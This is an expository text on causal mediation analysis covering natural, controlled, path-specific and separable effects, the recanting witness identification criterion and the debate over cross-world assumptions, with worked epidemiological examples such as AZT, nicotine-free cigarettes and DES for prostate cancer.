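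The natural direct effect of 0.32 depends on cross-world independence, even though the data come from a randomised trial. Of every 100 students, 60 would do little homework without the programme, and 40 would pass if they were in the programme and did little homework. Cross-world independence implies that 24 of these 40 are among the 60. But all 40 might be among them, because students who study little at home might learn more from the programme's lessons. The nested counterfactual then has a pass rate of 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.72 instead of 0.56, and the natural direct effect is 0.48. If the homework that students do in the programme is unrelated to what they would do outside it, every trial of the programme, of homework or of both could give the same results whether 24 or all 40 are among the 60.

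### Which question each effect answers

A school deciding whether to introduce the programme without controlling how much homework students do needs the total effect, which is 46 points. If it plans to require more than three hours of homework from everyone, it needs the controlled direct effect, which is 50 points. Similarly, a doctor who can tell all patients to take aspirin, or all to avoid it, needs the drug's controlled direct effect with or without aspirin, respectively.

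The natural direct effect is the effect A would have if a policy stopped A from influencing M but left M's other causes alone. In Pearl's example, a manufacturer wants to know whether its drug would still work in the population if a new version no longer caused the headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in varying amounts, so the manufacturer can't use a controlled direct effect to find out. A firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor also needs the natural direct effect, because it wants to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react to it.

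The natural indirect effect applies when a policy closes the direct route, as when a firm bluffs a competitor into reacting to a decision the firm has not made. At the school, someone might argue that the programme works only by getting students to do more homework, which a cheaper scheme could also do. Such a scheme would raise the pass rate by 3.5 points, the natural indirect effect, rather than 46.

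In hiring, the two natural effects correspond to different reforms. The firm described earlier hired half of the applicants of each sex, so the total effect of sex on hiring was zero. If the firm treated men's applications as though they came from women, its hiring rate for men would fall by 10 percentage points, which is the natural direct effect of changing sex from male to female. If men instead had the same distribution of qualifications as women, the rate would rise by 10 points, which is the natural indirect effect.

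Pearl also values direct effects because they carry over from one population to another. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly but also prevent some by preventing pregnancies, and the preventive effect depends on how many women would otherwise become pregnant. This argument works better for controlled effects than for natural ones. If 80% of students at another school already did much homework, the programme's natural direct effect there would be 0.44 rather than 0.32, even with the same pass rates as in the first table.

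Naimi and colleagues doubt that natural effects can guide policy. Their example is hormone therapy after menopause. Women on the therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so doctors find more of their breast cancers. The natural indirect effect depends on what would happen if each untreated woman got exactly the screening she would have had on the therapy. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot find out how much screening each woman would have had and assign it to her. Naimi and colleagues therefore recommend controlled direct effects for public health.

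Their objection is convincing for mammograms but less so for Pearl's drug. The manufacturer does not need to know how much aspirin each patient would take without the drug, because patients would take that amount on their own once the drug stopped causing headaches. Naimi and colleagues argue in response to such examples that removing the headache means intervening on another variable, so the effect is a controlled one in a larger graph. Pearl had acknowledged in 2001 that a more detailed model could represent the policy this way, but preferred to avoid the extra variables. Either way, the prediction assumes that the new version of the drug would otherwise act like the old one, which the manufacturer could check only by making it and running a trial.

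## Effects along chosen paths and the recanting witness, 2001 to 2005

With one mediator, only two routes lead from A to Y, and the natural direct and indirect effects cover both. Most graphs contain more. In the graph that Steen and Vansteelandt draw for the job-search study, the invitation to the workshops (A) may raise people's confidence in their own abilities (L). Confidence may help them find work (M), and all three may reduce depressive symptoms (Y). The invitation may also help people find work without making them more confident. Four routes therefore lead from A to Y:

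- A → Y
- A → L → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → L → M → Y

Someone planning a cheaper programme might ask how much the workshops achieve by teaching people to find work, apart from any gain in confidence. This is the effect along A → M → Y alone. Pearl defined such effects in the last part of his 2001 article but left open which ones are identified. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered that question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005).

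### Blocking arrows instead of fixing variables

Suppose we want the effect along A → L → M → Y. We can't hold L or M constant, because both have to change for this path to have any effect. Pearl therefore blocks arrows instead of fixing variables. His definition has three steps:

1. Choose the arrows that make up the paths of interest. All other arrows are blocked.
2. Modify the equations. An input that arrives along a chosen arrow stays as it is. For an input that arrives along a blocked arrow, substitute the value its source would have had under a*.
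3. Find the total effect on Y of changing A from a* to a in the modified model. This is the path-specific effect.

The equations for the job-search graph are

L = f_L(A, ε_L),  M = f_M(A, L, ε_M),  Y = f_Y(A, L, M, ε_Y).

To isolate A → L → M → Y, we block A → M, A → Y and L → Y. The modified equations are

L = f_L(A, ε_L),  M = f_M(a*, L, ε_M),  Y = f_Y(a*, L(a*), M, ε_Y).

Now we set A to a and substitute from left to right. L becomes L(a), so M becomes M(a*, L(a)), the value M would take if A were a* and L were L(a). The outcome is then

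Y(a*, L(a*), M(a*, L(a))).

The path-specific effect is the average difference between this nested counterfactual and Y(a*). The counterfactual uses two values of L, its value under a where L influences M and its value under a* where L influences Y directly. The same procedure gives a nested counterfactual for each of the four paths.

| Chosen path | Outcome when only this path carries the change |
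|---|---|
| A → Y | Y(a, L(a*), M(a*, L(a*))) |
| A → M → Y | Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, L(a*))) |
| A → L → Y | Y(a*, L(a), M(a*, L(a*))) |
| A → L → M → Y | Y(a*, L(a*), M(a*, L(a))) |

Blocking the arrow L → Y only stops it from transmitting the change in confidence that the invitation causes. The arrow is not deleted, so confident people still have fewer symptoms than others.

We can also choose several paths at once. The natural direct effect with respect to M uses Y(a, M(a*)). In this graph, that expands to Y(a, L(a), M(a*, L(a*))), so the natural direct effect is the effect along A → Y and A → L → Y together. The natural indirect effect covers the two paths that pass through M.

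The manufacturer would block an arrow in this sense by stopping its drug from causing headaches. Pearl thought such cases were common enough to suggest that controlling the inputs of causal mechanisms is more fundamental to causation than controlling their outputs, as setting a variable does.

### Two similar questions about AZT

Avin and colleagues take their example from AIDS patients treated with AZT, a harsh drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. The graph has these routes from AZT to survival:

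- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival

Headaches have no direct arrow to survival, but pneumonia does.

Suppose a doctor suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. The doctor could ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, and compare the answer with AZT's total effect. In the graph, this means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival. A doctor who suspects the painkillers would instead block the arrow from painkillers to survival.

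Each question blocks a single arrow at the end of a similar chain. If there are no hidden common causes, the effect in the question about painkillers can be identified from data, but the effect in the question about antibiotics cannot be identified even with unlimited experiments. To show why, Avin and colleagues use two rules that change which arrows are blocked without changing the effect.

The first rule moves blocks towards the treatment. If every arrow leaving a variable is blocked, we can unblock them all and block every arrow entering the variable instead. The variable then takes its reference value rather than responding to the treatment, but the variables further along the graph receive that reference value either way.

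The second rule removes redundant blocks. We can unblock an arrow if every path from A to Y through it contains another blocked arrow nearer to A. For example, if AZT → headaches is blocked, headaches are as they would be without AZT, so also blocking headaches → painkillers has no further effect.

For the painkillers, we start by blocking painkillers → survival. This is the only arrow leaving painkillers, so the first rule moves the block to headaches → painkillers. That is the only arrow leaving headaches, so the block moves again, to AZT → headaches. The doctor is therefore asking how AZT would affect survival if it did not cause headaches.

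In the antibiotics example, the first rule moves the block from antibiotics → survival to pneumonia → antibiotics. It cannot move the block further because pneumonia also has an open arrow to survival. Moving the block to AZT → pneumonia would also remove the deaths that AZT causes through pneumonia itself, and the doctor did not ask about a version of AZT that causes no pneumonia.

In a finite graph without loops, we can apply these rules only a limited number of times. Once neither rule applies, either every remaining blocked arrow leaves A, as with the painkillers, or some variable that A influences through an open path has both a blocked and an open arrow leaving it, as pneumonia does.

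### The criterion

Avin and colleagues call a variable such as pneumonia a recanting witness. A variable R, other than A itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains

- an open path from A to R,
- an open path from R to Y, and
- a blocked path from R to Y.

The name compares R to a witness who changes their story. Pneumonia must take the value it would have with AZT along the open path to survival, but the value it would have without AZT along the path through antibiotics.

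They proved that if there is a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identified, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. They also proved that if there is no recanting witness and the graph has no hidden common causes, the effect can be identified from experiments or from observational data that satisfy positivity.

Only the positive theorem requires that there be no hidden common causes. The homework example has no recanting witness, but the direct effect could not be identified from the data because motivation was not recorded. Shpitser's *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extended the criterion to graphs with hidden common causes.

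In the job-search graph, L is a recanting witness if we choose exactly one of the two paths through it. This applies to the effects along A → L → Y alone and along A → L → M → Y alone. It also applies to the natural direct and indirect effects with respect to M, each of which includes one path through L and excludes the other. This is why identifying natural effects requires that A affect no confounder of M and Y. Recording L does not remove this requirement, because we would still not know how L(a) and L(a*) are related in the same person.

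We can also apply the test by looking only at the arrows that leave A. There is a recanting witness if two paths to Y begin with the same arrow and we have chosen only one of them. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) still uses the criterion in this form. In the AZT graph, the paths AZT → pneumonia → survival and AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival begin with the same arrow, but for the question about antibiotics we want only the first.

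### Setting the treatment on each arrow

The proof of the positive theorem also leads to a formula. If there is no recanting witness, we can apply the two rules until every blocked arrow leaves A. Each of the other variables then has a single value throughout the nested counterfactual. For the path A → M → Y, for example, L always has its value under a*. If the noise terms are independent, potential outcomes of different variables are independent even when they involve different values of A, so we can multiply their probabilities and obtain each factor from an experiment.

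Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, describe these effects as the results of edge interventions. An edge intervention sets the value of A separately for each arrow that leaves it. In the job-search graph, let the arrows to L, M and Y carry the values a_L, a_M and a_Y. The distribution of the outcome is then

Σ_l Σ_m P(Y = y | A = a_Y, L = l, M = m) P(M = m | A = a_M, L = l) P(L = l | A = a_L).

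Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the general version the edge g-formula. If the three arrows carry the same value, it is the ordinary g-formula, and in a graph without L it gives the mediation formula. To find the effect along A → M → Y, we set a_M to a and the other two to a*, which gives

Σ_l Σ_m P(Y = y | a*, l, m) P(m | a, l) P(l | a*).

We then subtract the probability of the same outcome when all three arrows carry a*. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists positivity, no unmeasured confounding and cross-world independence as the assumptions this requires. The analyst must still record L, because L confounds M and Y.

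For the AZT question about painkillers, let H stand for headaches. If the results of experiments are available, the probability of survival is

Σ_h P(Y(a, h) = 1) P(H(a*) = h).

One experiment would give the distribution of headaches without AZT, and another would give the survival rate when researchers set both AZT and headaches.

Edge interventions can express the effects along only half of the possible sets of paths in the job-search graph. The graph has four paths, so there are sixteen ways to choose a set of them, including all or none. Three arrows leave A, and each can carry one of two values, so there are eight edge interventions. They correspond to the eight sets that include both or neither of the paths through L. The other eight sets include only one of these paths, which makes L a recanting witness.

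Although the natural direct effect with respect to M is not identified in this graph, two similar effects are. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) gives formulas for both, in which A → Y carries a and A → M carries a*. They differ only in the value on A → L:

- If A → L carries a*, we get the effect along A → Y alone, from Σ_l Σ_m P(Y = y | a, l, m) P(m | a*, l) P(l | a*).
- If A → L carries a, we get the combined effect along A → Y and both paths through L, from Σ_l Σ_m P(Y = y | a, l, m) P(m | a*, l) P(l | a).

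An analyst can thus count either all or none of the effect through L as direct. The natural direct effect includes A → L → Y but not A → L → M → Y.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen place edge interventions between ordinary interventions and path interventions in a hierarchy. An ordinary intervention gives the same value to every arrow that leaves A, and the single-world model is enough to identify its result. An edge intervention can give those arrows different values. If the differences matter for Y, identification also requires the cross-world independences of an NPSEM-IE. A path intervention sets A separately for each path. If it can't be expressed as an edge intervention, even an NPSEM-IE does not identify its result.

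Path interventions can describe some choices of paths that Pearl's blocked arrows cannot. Suppose a drug changes blood pressure through two hormones, and blood pressure affects survival through the heart and the kidneys. We might choose the path through the first hormone and the heart, and the path through the second hormone and the kidneys. Every arrow is on one of these paths, so there is no arrow to block. A path intervention can still describe the choice by assigning one blood pressure for the heart and another for the kidneys. The result is not identified, because each hormone would have to respond to a along one path and to a* along another.

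Even path interventions cannot express some effects. For example, Robins considered in 1986 the direct effect among people whose M would be the same with and without the treatment. To select these people, we need to know M under both values of A, which would mean giving the arrow A → M two values at once.

### A counterexample with two models

Avin and colleagues prove the negative theorem with two alternative models. In their graph, A affects R, R affects V and Y, and V affects Y. We can read A as a drug, R as pneumonia, V as antibiotics and Y as nausea, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Doctors give antibiotics to everyone with pneumonia and nobody else, so V = R. Pneumonia and antibiotics each cause nausea, and half of the patients with neither have it anyway, so Y = 1 if V is 1, R is 1 or a fair coin lands heads.

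The two models differ only in how pneumonia responds to the drug. In each model there are three equally common types of patient.

| Share of patients | R(0) and R(1) in model one | R(0) and R(1) in model two |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In model one, the drug causes pneumonia in a third of patients and prevents it in the other two thirds. In model two, it prevents pneumonia in a third of patients and changes nothing for the rest.

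No experiment can distinguish these models. In both, two thirds of patients have pneumonia without the drug and one third with it, so a trial of the drug gives the same results. Experiments that set pneumonia or antibiotics directly also give the same results, because V and Y respond to their causes in the same way in both models. The observational data are the same too, because A is a fair coin flip unrelated to the type of patient.

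For the effect along A → R → V → Y, patients take antibiotics as they would with the drug, so V = R(1), but their pneumonia affects nausea directly as it would without the drug, through R(0). Nausea therefore occurs if R(1) is 1, if R(0) is 1, or if the coin lands heads.

In model one, every patient has either R(0) = 1 or R(1) = 1, so the probability of nausea is 1. In model two, this is true of only two thirds of patients. Half of the remaining third have nausea because of the coin, so the probability is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

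Without the drug, the probability of nausea is 5/6 in both models, since two thirds of patients have pneumonia and half of the others have nausea anyway. The path-specific effect is therefore 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 in model one and 5/6 − 5/6 = 0 in model two.

The two models differ in the share of patients who get pneumonia only if they take the drug. In the nested counterfactual, these patients receive antibiotics but do not have pneumonia, which raises their chance of nausea from a half to one. The change in antibiotics makes no difference for everyone else, so the effect is half the share of patients in whom the drug causes pneumonia. A drug trial cannot show that share, for the same reason that a trial of the job-training programme cannot show how many people the programme helped. The trial results are consistent with any share from zero to a third, and the two models are the extremes.

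The total effect of the drug on nausea is 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6 in both models. In model one, the drug therefore reduces nausea overall, although its effect along A → R → V → Y increases nausea by 1/6. Its effect along A → R → Y is also 1/6, because V and R play the same part in causing nausea. Neither path-specific effect includes the benefit to patients whom the drug saves from pneumonia. These patients avoid nausea only if both the pneumonia and the antibiotics are removed, and each path-specific effect removes only one of them.

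In the same graph, experiments do identify the effect of pneumonia itself on nausea through antibiotics. R is now the cause, so we can set it to 1 on the arrow to V and to 0 on the arrow to Y. The probability of nausea is

Σ_v P(Y(R = 0, V = v) = 1) P(V(R = 1) = v) = 1.

Without pneumonia or antibiotics, it is 1/2, so the effect is 1/2 in both models. The models differ in how R would respond to the drug, but this calculation doesn't use that information.

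### Why independent noise does not help

Independent noise terms are enough to identify natural effects with a single mediator, because Y(a, m) and M(a*) have separate noise terms. But R(0) and R(1) both depend on ε_R, and assuming that ε_R is independent of the other noise terms does not determine how R(0) and R(1) are related. All the noise terms in the counterexample are independent, so the effect is not identified even under an NPSEM-IE.

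One might suspect that the example depends on the strict rule for antibiotics. Avin and colleagues also give a more general argument, in which V need not equal R. The probability of the nested outcome is

Σ_r Σ_r' Σ_v P(Y(r, v) = y) P(V(r') = v) P(R(0) = r, R(1) = r').

Experiments give the first two factors but not the third. If the first two are invertible when written as matrices, two models that differ in the third factor also differ in the distribution of Y.

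When R and V are binary, expanding the sum shows that the third factor matters only if R influences V and the two interact in their effect on Y. Otherwise we need only the separate distributions of R(0) and R(1), which experiments provide. A linear model without interactions therefore still identifies the effect along every path, as Wright's product rule suggests, although the graph alone does not.

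Avin and colleagues extend the result from this small graph to any graph with a recanting witness. They first apply their two rules until neither works. Some variable other than A then has both a blocked and an open arrow leaving it. They pick one of its blocked arrows and unblock all the others, which they can do because they prove that adding blocks to an unidentified effect never makes it identified. They then combine the remaining equations to get a model with the same shape as the one for A, R, V and Y, where a single blocked arrow leaves R.

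### How much the data leave open

The range of possible values can be narrow even with a recanting witness. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people who get the booklet in the job-search study are confident, compared with 60% of people invited to the workshops, and that nothing else confounds the variables. The other figures are as follows.

| | Not confident | Confident |
|---|---|---|
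| Find work with the booklet | 30% | 50% |
| Find work with the workshops | 40% | 70% |
| Have symptoms with the booklet, no work | 50% | 30% |
| Have symptoms with the booklet, in work | 30% | 20% |

For the path A → M → Y, we keep confidence as it is with the booklet and change only the chance of finding work. The chance rises by 10 points for the 60% who are not confident, and work lowers their rate of symptoms by 20 points. For the confident 40%, the figures are 20 points and 10 points. The effect is

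0.6 × 0.10 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0.20 × (−0.10) = −0.02,

a reduction of two percentage points.

For the path A → L → M → Y, people find work at the rate that matches their confidence with the workshops, but their symptoms respond as if they had the confidence they have with the booklet. If the workshops make a person confident, their chance of finding work along this path rises by 20 percentage points, which lowers their chance of symptoms by 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. If the workshops make a confident person lose confidence, their chance of finding work along this path falls by 20 percentage points, which raises their chance of symptoms by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

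The data show only that the share of confident people rises by 20 points. If the workshops make 20% of people confident and discourage nobody, the effect is −0.04 × 0.2 = −0.008. At the other extreme, if they make 60% confident and discourage 40%, the effect is −0.04 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = −0.016. So the effect could be a reduction of 0.8 to 1.6 points, and no experiment on these variables would narrow the range.

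The combined effect of both paths through confidence is identified, because L then takes the same value wherever it appears. With the booklet, 44% of people who are not confident have symptoms, compared with 25% of confident people. Raising the confident share from 40% to 60% therefore lowers the overall rate by 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.038, or 3.8 points.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows this pattern for the whole of the total effect. It goes from Y(a) to Y(a*) in four steps, changing the value of A on one path at a time:

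1. A → Y gives Y(a*, L(a), M(a, L(a))).
2. A → L → Y gives Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, L(a))).
3. A → L → M → Y gives Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, L(a*))).
4. A → M → Y gives Y(a*, L(a*), M(a*, L(a*))).

Only the outcome after the second step contains both L(a) and L(a*), so data do not identify the second and third changes separately. They do identify the sum of these two changes, and each of the changes along A → Y and A → M → Y.

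### An objection to the criterion

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, find it implausible that, under the criterion, more information can make an effect harder to identify. If nobody records L, the graph contains only A, M and Y, and the direct effect appears to be identified. Once somebody records L, it becomes a recanting witness, and the effect is no longer identified.

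But recording L only reveals a problem that was already there. L is a common cause of M and Y, so if the analyst leaves it out of the data, it becomes a hidden confounder. The smaller graph, which assumes no hidden common causes, is then wrong, and the mediation formula does not in general give the direct effect.

Gong and Zhu also propose a different definition, under which the effect is identified even if there is a recanting witness. They calculate the variables along the chosen path with an independent draw of the noise terms. In the nausea example, with A otherwise at 0, they take whether one patient would have pneumonia without the drug and combine it with whether another, randomly chosen patient would take antibiotics if given the drug. The probability that the first patient has no pneumonia and the second takes antibiotics is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The effect is half of that, or 1/18, in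 both models.

This number is easy to calculate from experiments because it no longer depends on how R(0) and R(1) are related within a patient. For the same reason, it cannot replace the effect in Pearl's definition. In model two, the drug never leads anyone to take antibiotics they would not otherwise have taken, so it cannot cause nausea along that path. But the new definition still gives an increase of 1/18.

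## Splitting the treatment into components, from 2010

Robins and Richardson explained in 2010 that an analyst with data on A, M and Y can calculate the natural direct effect under an NPSEM-IE, because that model implies cross-world independence. The single-world model does not imply it, so an analyst who assumes that model can only calculate a range for the effect. No experiment that sets A, M or both can settle which model is right.

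### Two slogans

Some statisticians reject effects of this kind under the slogan "no causation without manipulation". They hold that a causal claim should describe the result of an intervention that someone could carry out, at least in principle. They do not regard a theory as scientific if it gives a value for the natural direct effect that no experiment could show to be wrong.

Pearl's slogan is "causation before manipulation", by which he means that causes act whether or not anybody can manipulate them. One philosophical argument for this position, though not Pearl's own, is that potential outcomes of different variables can depend on each other only through common causes. If a graph includes all the common causes, only independent noise remains, so cross-world independence follows.

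Robins and Richardson point out that the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than the first slogan suggests. Many experiments are unethical or impossible in practice. The participants may also differ from the people in the original data, and researchers must assume that their intervention changes nothing except the variable it sets.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes a plausible case in which the two models differ, so the choice between them can matter in practice. The case uses two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Researchers randomly select people for a trial (A = 1), in which they randomly assign ivermectin (M). People outside the trial (A = 0) can buy the drug in local shops. Ivermectin sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages sight, so the trial has a clinic that treats this reaction. The outcome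 Y is poor vision nine months later.

In this invented example, half of the people accept any medical care on offer and the other half avoid it, but nobody records which half each person belongs to. Outside the trial, only the first half buy ivermectin. Without ivermectin, 30% of people end up with poor vision. With it, 20% do, or 10% if they also use the clinic. The recorded data are as follows.

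| | Poor vision without ivermectin | Poor vision with ivermectin | Share taking ivermectin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the trial (no clinic) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| In the trial (clinic) | 30% | 15% | 50% |

The natural direct effect of A is the effect of opening the clinic to people who decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × (15 − 20) + 0.5 × (30 − 30), a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. But the people who choose the drug are also the ones who would use the clinic. Their rate would fall from 20% to 10%, so the true effect is a reduction of 5 points.

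Outside the trial, willingness to accept care affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on vision, because people there have no clinic. In the trial, it affects vision but not who takes the drug. An experiment that randomised both A and M would therefore reproduce the vision figures in the table and show no sign of confounding. An analyst using an NPSEM-IE has to draw willingness as a hidden common cause of M and Y, while one using the single-world model can leave it out. The two may thus disagree about which graph is true even when they agree on all the facts.

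Being in the trial has two components, the lottery and the clinic. Researchers could find the true effect with a different experiment, in which they open a clinic for people outside the trial without the lottery.

### Nicotine-free cigarettes

Robins and Richardson proposed this kind of split in 2010. They found it odd that Pearl, to show that natural effects mattered, described manipulations that did not set the mediator, such as removing a drug's side effect.

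In their version, manufacturers will soon sell nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial has already compared smokers (A = 1) with people who gave up (A = 0) and recorded high blood pressure (M) and heart attacks (Y). We want to know how many smokers would have heart attacks if they all switched to the new cigarettes. Let N stand for nicotine and O for the other components of cigarettes. In the trial N and O both equal A, because smokers get both and ex-smokers get neither. Assume that

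- nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure,
- the other components do not affect blood pressure, and
- blood pressure and heart attacks have no hidden common cause.

People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of ex-smokers, so their outcome would be the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)). It is also the result of a single intervention that sets N to 0 and O to 1. The g-formula for the larger graph gives

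P(Y(N = 0, O = 1) = 1) = Σ_m P(Y = 1 | O = 1, M = m) P(M = m | N = 0)

= Σ_m P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) P(M = m | A = 0).

The second line holds because everyone in the trial with O = 1 is a smoker and everyone with N = 0 is an ex-smoker. The result matches the mediation formula, but the derivation requires only the single-world model.

Suppose 40% of smokers and 20% of ex-smokers have high blood pressure. Among smokers, 10% of those with high blood pressure and 4% of those without it have a heart attack, compared with 6% and 2% among ex-smokers. Overall, 6.4% of smokers and 2.8% of ex-smokers have heart attacks. For nicotine-free cigarettes, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.052, or 5.2%. Removing the nicotine would therefore reduce the risk of a heart attack by a third as much as quitting smoking would.

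Nobody in the trial smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, so the data violate positivity for N = 0 and O = 1. The missing arrows still let us estimate how often people who smoked them would have heart attacks. Nicotine has no arrow to heart attacks, so at each level of blood pressure the rate would be the same as in ordinary smokers. We can learn what their blood pressure would be from ex-smokers, because the other components have no arrow to blood pressure.

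When the new cigarettes go on sale, researchers can give them to a random sample of smokers and see whether 5.2% have heart attacks. The prediction could fail even if every experiment on smoking and blood pressure supported the original graph. Robins and Richardson imagine a substance in the body that lowers blood pressure unless nicotine occupies its receptors, and that damages the heart only in the presence of the other components. In ex-smokers it affects only blood pressure, and in smokers it affects only the heart. It would affect both in people who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, so the formula would be wrong for the same reason as in the river blindness example.

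The derivation also works when it is unclear what setting the mediator would mean, a common problem with mediators such as obesity. It requires only that two conditions hold in a future trial that randomises N and O separately. Blood pressure must have the same distribution whatever the value of O, and among people with the same blood pressure, heart attacks must be equally common whatever the value of N.

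### A confounder that smoking affects

Let L now be exercise, which lowers both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack, and suppose that smoking makes people exercise less. Robins and Richardson distinguish three possibilities:

- **Only nicotine affects exercise.** People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes then exercise as much as ex-smokers. Their chance of a heart attack comes from the earlier formula for the effect along A → Y alone, which contains P(l | A = 0).
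- **Only the other components affect exercise.** They then exercise as little as smokers. The chance comes from the earlier formula for the combined effect along A → Y and both paths through L, which contains P(l | A = 1).
- **Both affect exercise.** The formula then requires P(l | N = 0, O = 1), which the trial cannot supply because nobody in it had that combination.

Under an NPSEM-IE, the effects in the first two cases are both identified. But at most one of the two formulas can predict what nicotine-free cigarettes would do. Data on smokers and ex-smokers can't show which one, but a trial with four arms, one for each combination of N and O, could.

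Both formulas can be useful at once if cigarettes have three components that act separately. Suppose tar directly affects only exercise, nicotine only blood pressure, and everything else only the heart. The formula with P(l | A = 0) then predicts the result of removing both nicotine and tar, and the formula with P(l | A = 1) predicts the result of removing nicotine alone. In general, if each arrow leaving A has its own component, every edge intervention corresponds to a product that somebody might make.

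No such product would yield the natural direct effect with respect to blood pressure, because exercise is a recanting witness. If both nicotine and the other components affect exercise, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still answer the practical question, but its result would not match any nested counterfactual in the original graph.

### Identical receptors in the neck and heart

Some treatments have no part to remove, unlike a cigarette, which is easy to imagine without nicotine. In another of Robins and Richardson's examples, nicotine is the only harmful chemical in cigarettes. It raises blood pressure by binding to receptors in the neck, and it damages the heart's arteries by binding to receptors of the same type there. The body also makes some nicotine, which researchers have measured before the trial.

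To isolate the direct effect on the heart, we would have to keep cigarette nicotine out of the neck but let it reach the heart, without affecting the body's own nicotine in either place. Robins and Richardson consider a microscopic "nano-cage" around the cells in the neck, but it would block both kinds of nicotine, because they are chemically identical. Someone who accepts "no causation without manipulation" could conclude that the direct effect is meaningless here. Pearl's supporters could reply that it is obviously meaningful, so the slogan must be wrong.

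Robins and Richardson then propose a hypothetical intervention that would give the effect a meaning. Chemists might one day attach a marker to the nicotine in cigarettes and build a cage that traps only marked molecules. If marked nicotine otherwise acted like ordinary nicotine, the usual formula would predict the result. But nobody can yet check how marked nicotine would behave, so the proposal gives little reason to trust the estimate. Robins and Richardson think the exercise is worthwhile because it sometimes leads to a practical intervention and otherwise shows how far-fetched the required one is.

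### Deaths that prevent the outcome

Splitting the treatment has been particularly useful when there are competing events, meaning events that make the outcome impossible. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trial in which 1,000 prostate cancer patients receive a treatment and 1,000 receive a placebo. After three years, 100 patients on the treatment and 200 on placebo have died of prostate cancer, but 150 on the treatment and only 50 on placebo have died of other causes, mainly heart disease. The treatment may work against the cancer, or it may reduce cancer deaths only because it causes some patients to die of something else first.

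The older definitions are awkward here. A controlled direct effect would require preventing every death from other causes, which nobody knows how to do. We could instead consider only patients who would survive other causes with or without the treatment, but we can't tell who they are.

The treatment in the example is DES, an estrogen. It suppresses testosterone, which prostate tumours need to grow, but it also promotes blood clotting. Stensrud and colleagues therefore split it into a component A_Y that acts on the cancer and a component A_D that acts on other causes of death. The separable direct effect is the effect of A_Y on death from prostate cancer while A_D stays fixed, and the separable indirect effect is the effect of A_D on the same outcome while A_Y stays fixed.

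Suppose that the deaths from other causes all come first and have no causes in common with the deaths from prostate cancer. Of the 850 treated patients who remain, 100 (11.8%) die of prostate cancer. A drug with only the A_Y component would leave 950 patients at risk, as the placebo does, and 11.8% of them, or 112, would die of prostate cancer. So 88 of the 100 fewer cancer deaths are due to the action on the cancer, and the other 12 are due to patients dying of something else first.

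With real data, the same calculation proceeds month by month among patients with the same covariates. It relies on two "dismissible component conditions". Among patients who are still alive, A_D must not affect the chance of dying of prostate cancer in the next month, and A_Y must not affect the chance of dying of other causes in that month. An unrecorded common cause of both kinds of death, such as smoking, would violate these conditions.

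Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to an old trial of DES, comparing 125 patients on a high dose with 127 on a placebo. They adjusted for age, daily activity, haemoglobin and earlier heart disease.

| | Died of prostate cancer within three years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 14% | 8–20% |
| A_Y component only | 15% | 9–21% |
| Placebo | 21% | 15–28% |

The separable direct effect is a reduction of 6 points, and the separable indirect effect is a reduction of 1 point. A second estimation method gave reductions of 5 points and 1 point. The intervals are wide, but the estimates suggest that DES reduced cancer deaths mostly by suppressing testosterone.

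The split is much less natural for statins and dementia. Statins lower cholesterol, which probably reduces both dementia and deaths from heart disease, so the two effects share a mechanism. To separate them, Stensrud and colleagues have to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small blood vessels of the brain. They accept that the effect is well defined, but warn that the dismissible component conditions are hard to judge for a device that nobody can build.

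Some outcomes, such as quality of life, have no value after death. For these outcomes, *Causal Inference for All* (2026) discusses a version of the separable effect, the effect of A_Y among people who would be alive at a given value of A_D. If A_Y does not affect survival, these people are the survivors in two arms of a four-arm trial, so the definition involves no cross-world comparison.

### Isolation conditions

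Separable effects are direct and indirect effects only under full isolation, a condition that Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*. Under this condition, A_Y affects the competing event only through the outcome, and A_D affects the outcome only through the competing event. The effect of A_Y on the outcome is then the whole direct effect, and the effect of A_D is the whole indirect effect.

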